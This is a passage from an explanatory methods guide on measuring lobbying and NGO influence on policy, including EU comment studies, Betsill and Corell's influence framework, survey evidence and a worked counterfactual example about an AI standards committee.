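| Freedom-of-information releases | Emails, minutes and internal memos | Anything that officials withhold or never wrote down |
| Committee lists | Members and their employers | Consultants' clients; who wrote which sentence |
| Court filings | Contract terms, offers and the dates of negotiations | Sealed documents; deals that never led to a lawsuit |

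Freedom-of-information releases are the best source on officials' reasoning, but what is released depends on who asks. Campaign groups, which had the most reason to look for contact with industry, obtained many of the documents on the EU's AI Act. Court filings are also selective, but the other side can challenge what they contain.

Combining several kinds of records works better than relying on one. *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) studied 482 regulations that the European Commission adopted without a vote in the European Parliament or the Council. The Commission publishes a draft of each one and takes comments for four weeks, so Logeart could compare each draft with the adopted text. The data include 129,153 comments and a register of meetings with commissioners, their staff and the heads of departments. The Commission has no legal duty to answer comments, so it has less reason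 than an American agency to cite a comment merely to protect itself in court.

Logeart measured the success of comments in two ways. Software counted a comment as successful if any of its wording appeared in the passages that the Commission had changed, and Logeart also used the language model GPT-4 to assess whether the change met the request. Excluding those from private citizens and anonymous senders, 29% of comments succeeded by the first measure and 13% by the second, so the choice of measure can more than double the success rate.

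Logeart then compared similar comments from organisations that had and hadn't met senior officials before the final text. Comments from those that had met officials had 22% to 29% higher odds of success. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since 29% higher odds would raise a 13% chance to about 16%. It may also partly reflect better arguments, because Logeart matched comments on crude measures of quality, such as their length and average word length.

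The published draft is a good baseline for measuring the effect of the comments, but not of earlier lobbying. The software could trace only about 11% of the changed text to a particular comment. The rest may have come from requests that the Commission reworded, from private conversations or from officials' own corrections.

### Betsill and Corell's method

Influence is hard to measure in international negotiations because governments often bargain in private and NGOs have no vote. Andresen and Gulbrandsen note that studies of NGOs have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) presents a method designed to avoid this confusion.

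Under one definition, influence occurs when NGOs intentionally pass on information that changes negotiators' behaviour. Unlike Nagel's definition, this one requires a message. That makes it easier to test, but it leaves out most structural power and cases where officials merely anticipate an objection.

Klohn sets out the 2008 version of the method. The researcher collects evidence on what NGOs did, whom they could reach and what leverage they had. The researcher also collects evidence on how others behaved, such as whether negotiators discussed the NGOs' issues, adopted their terms or put their wording into the agreement. The evidence should come from documents, press reports, interviews and direct observation, so the researcher can check each source against the others. The researcher then uses process tracing and asks what would have happened if the NGOs had stayed away.

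Five indicators determine the final rating. Three concern the process:

- how negotiators understood the issue
- what got onto the agenda
- whether key states changed their positions

The other two indicators are whether the agreement gives NGOs a role in later decisions and whether it adopts their position on the substance. Influence is low if NGOs took part but affected none of the five indicators, and moderate if they affected only the process. Accounts of the high rating differ. Klohn's requires an effect on all five indicators, while Rietig's requires success in shaping the process and a link to the outcome. An NGO that set the agenda and won one clause would have high influence by Rietig's account but not by Klohn's, so researchers should state which rule they used.

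The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training would probably rate as moderate on this scale, since it affected the debate in Europe more than it affected the law.

*A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) applied the method to the Kyoto Protocol and the UN convention on desertification. The desertification talks illustrate why attendance is a poor measure. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on such talks, recorded 15 NGOs at the first session and more than 50 active ones at the fifth, and wrote that the NGOs were very positive about their ability to influence decisions. The growth shows better access, and the NGOs' confidence is only their own judgement. Expertise did not guarantee influence either. Corell examined why scientific experts had so little effect on the same convention, though its subject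 was complex enough to need their advice.

*NGO Diplomacy*, a 2008 book edited by Betsill and Corell, extends the method to other negotiations. It attributes differences in influence to how well NGOs coordinated, how much access they had, whether other institutions dealt with the same issue, and their alliances with key states. *Limited agency*, Down To Earth's review of the book, reports that NGOs had fairly moderate influence on Kyoto but turned forest conservation from an economic issue into an ecological and human rights one. The reviewer still thought the book did little to explain when NGOs make a difference.

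Rietig used the method to study academics at the UN climate talks, observing 84 meetings, interviewing 21 government representatives and 13 academics, and surveying 36 academics. Academics had the most influence when they advised a government before it settled its national position, and when they could see the negotiating text, often as members of a delegation. The best chance to change a country's position may have passed by the time most observers know what it is, so researchers studying AI standards or treaties should start with the national meetings that prepare each position. Rietig attended as a representative of the research organisations, which gave unusually good access but may have encouraged a favourable view of those organisations.

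Even an observer in the building will miss some contacts. In *April 5 Reaction Paper for Emily*, Greenspan (2005) quotes Betsill and Corell on NGO representatives who phoned delegates, waited in corridors and searched "trash cans and copy machines".

### Asking NGOs and officials

Observation on that scale is possible for only a few negotiations. For *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2015), Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues instead surveyed NGOs that work with the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. They counted business associations and trade unions as NGOs. Of a random sample of 900, 423 replied. Each rated its influence, from 1 (none) to 10 (extremely high), on the body it knew best.

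Access was the most consistent predictor of a high rating. On a scale from 0 (no opportunities to take part) to 3 (many), each step went with a rating 0.52 points higher at the UN, a difference of $3 \times 0.52 \approx 1.6$ points across the full scale. The full-scale difference was 3.3 points at the Environment Programme and 3.6 at the three regional organisations. Supplying information also went with higher ratings at the UN, as the exchange model predicts, but not at the regional organisations. Tallberg and colleagues suggest this is because NGOs there deal more with human rights and security, where governments guard their control closely. Neither an NGO's number of staff nor its campaigns to mobilise public opinion made a systematic difference.

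The same person reported both access and influence, which weakens the main result. Someone who thinks highly of the organisation's work may rate both highly. Influential organisations may also get access because officials already listen to them. Organisations that depend on membership fees have a reason to exaggerate to impress members, so Tallberg and colleagues compared them with organisations that don't and found no significant difference in average ratings. But this test would miss exaggeration that was equally common in both groups.

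They also interviewed 19 officials and government representatives at the UN. These interviewees did not see systematic differences between the kinds of NGO that might have had reasons to distort their answers. Of those interviewed, 87% named expertise, information about the people affected or informal contacts as sources of influence. This supports the exchange model, though officials have reason to prefer that explanation to one in which they give in to pressure.

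Similar surveys would work for AI standards committees and safety summits, where a researcher can find the participants but not the drafts. The ratings would be more useful for comparing organisations than for measuring how much any of them changed a text. In the UN sample, for example, 45% of NGOs rated their influence at 6 or higher, but those ratings can't be converted into changes to a text.

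### Designing a study of a closed venue

Researchers can reduce these problems if they settle most of their method before they know who won.

1. Choose the decisions from a body's full list of planned work, including items it later dropped.
2. Split each decision into issues small enough to score, such as the deadline for reporting an incident.
3. Date every position, and score each actor on its earliest one, because later ones may already be compromises.
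4. Write down the baseline, such as the existing rule or the first internal draft, before scoring anything.
5. Compare all the drafts, with two people who don't know the actors' positions marking the direction of each change.
6. List the rival explanations and look for evidence that fits one of them but not the others.
7. Interview people on both sides about the same change, separately.
8. Report a range, and state which assumption produces each end of it.

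A list of planned work leaves out ideas that were dropped before anyone listed them. Dür suggests choosing issues both by sampling official proposals and by asking randomly chosen lobbyists what they worked on most recently. The lobbyists may mention proposals they helped to stop. Dividing a standard into more separate decisions also leaves fewer actors with a recorded position on each one.

Rival explanations need evidence of different strengths. IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* describes a study that traced a network's campaign for a higher fee in Uganda. The study found that the Uganda Wildlife Authority did not raise the fee simply because the network had suggested it. The researchers used Bayesian updating, which adjusts the odds that a claim is true according to how much better a piece of evidence fits that claim than its rival:

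$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the rival is true})}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks a standards committee is three times as likely to have dropped a test because of its cost as because a developer asked it to. The odds that the developer caused the change are then 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The researcher finds an email in which the editor asks the developer for replacement wording, and estimates that such an email would exist in 60% of cases where the developer caused the change and 10% of cases where cost did. The email multiplies the odds by 6, to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. A record showing only that the two had met would be weaker evidence. It might exist in 90% of cases where the developer caused the change and 60% of cases where cost did, so it would raise the odds only to 1 to 2, or 33%. These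 percentages are judgements, but writing them down lets others challenge them.

Interviews are most useful when people admit things against their own interest. If a lobbyist admits that the committee had already planned a change, or an editor admits to copying a company's sentence, the researcher can give the statement more weight than the usual claims and denials.

### An example with 20 demands

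Suppose a standards committee revises a draft on testing AI models, and a trade association of developers asks for 20 changes that would ease its requirements. The final text includes 12 of them, and the association tells its members that it had a 60% success rate.

To find out what would have happened anyway, a researcher picks 20 comparable points in the same draft on which nobody lobbied. Before seeing the final text, the researcher decides what a lighter duty would look like on each. The committee lightened 9 of those 20. If it would have treated the association's 20 points in the same way, about 9 of the demands would have succeeded without any lobbying. The association's share is therefore

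$$20 \times \left(\frac{12}{20} - \frac{9}{20}\right) = 3.$$

It can take credit for at most about 3 of its 20 demands. The estimate is a maximum because someone else who wanted the same changes may have caused some of those 3. It depends on several assumptions:

- The two sets of points were equally likely to change without lobbying. If the association asked mostly for things that the committee was already inclined to give, 3 is too high. If it fought mainly on the hardest points, 3 is too low.
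- The association's work did not affect the other 20 points. If the committee lightened 4 of the 9 because it expected the association to object, only 5 would have changed without the association, and its share of the 20 demands rises to 7.
- The association's requests never backfired. If the committee refused a change partly because developers had asked for it, the 3 is a net figure, and the association caused more than 3 of its successes.
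- The 20 demands were sincere. Padding the list with requests the association expected to lose would make 3 too low.

The sample is also small. Even if the lobbying had no effect, a gap of 3 or more in the association's favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. A researcher would need about 170 points in each group to reliably detect a difference between 60% and 45%. Most AI standards would provide fewer, so the researcher would have to combine several decisions.

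Suppose the researcher also finds that a national delegation asked for the same changes and would probably have won 2 of the 3 on its own. That would lower the estimate of the association's influence from 3 demands to 1, while the possibility that the committee anticipated its objections would raise it to 7. The researcher should report a range of 1 to 7, with 3 as the estimate if neither complication applies, and add that chance could explain the whole difference. The comparison also doesn't show which demands the association won by lobbying. To identify those, the researcher has to trace the 12 successes one at a time, starting with any in which the final text uses the association's own wording.
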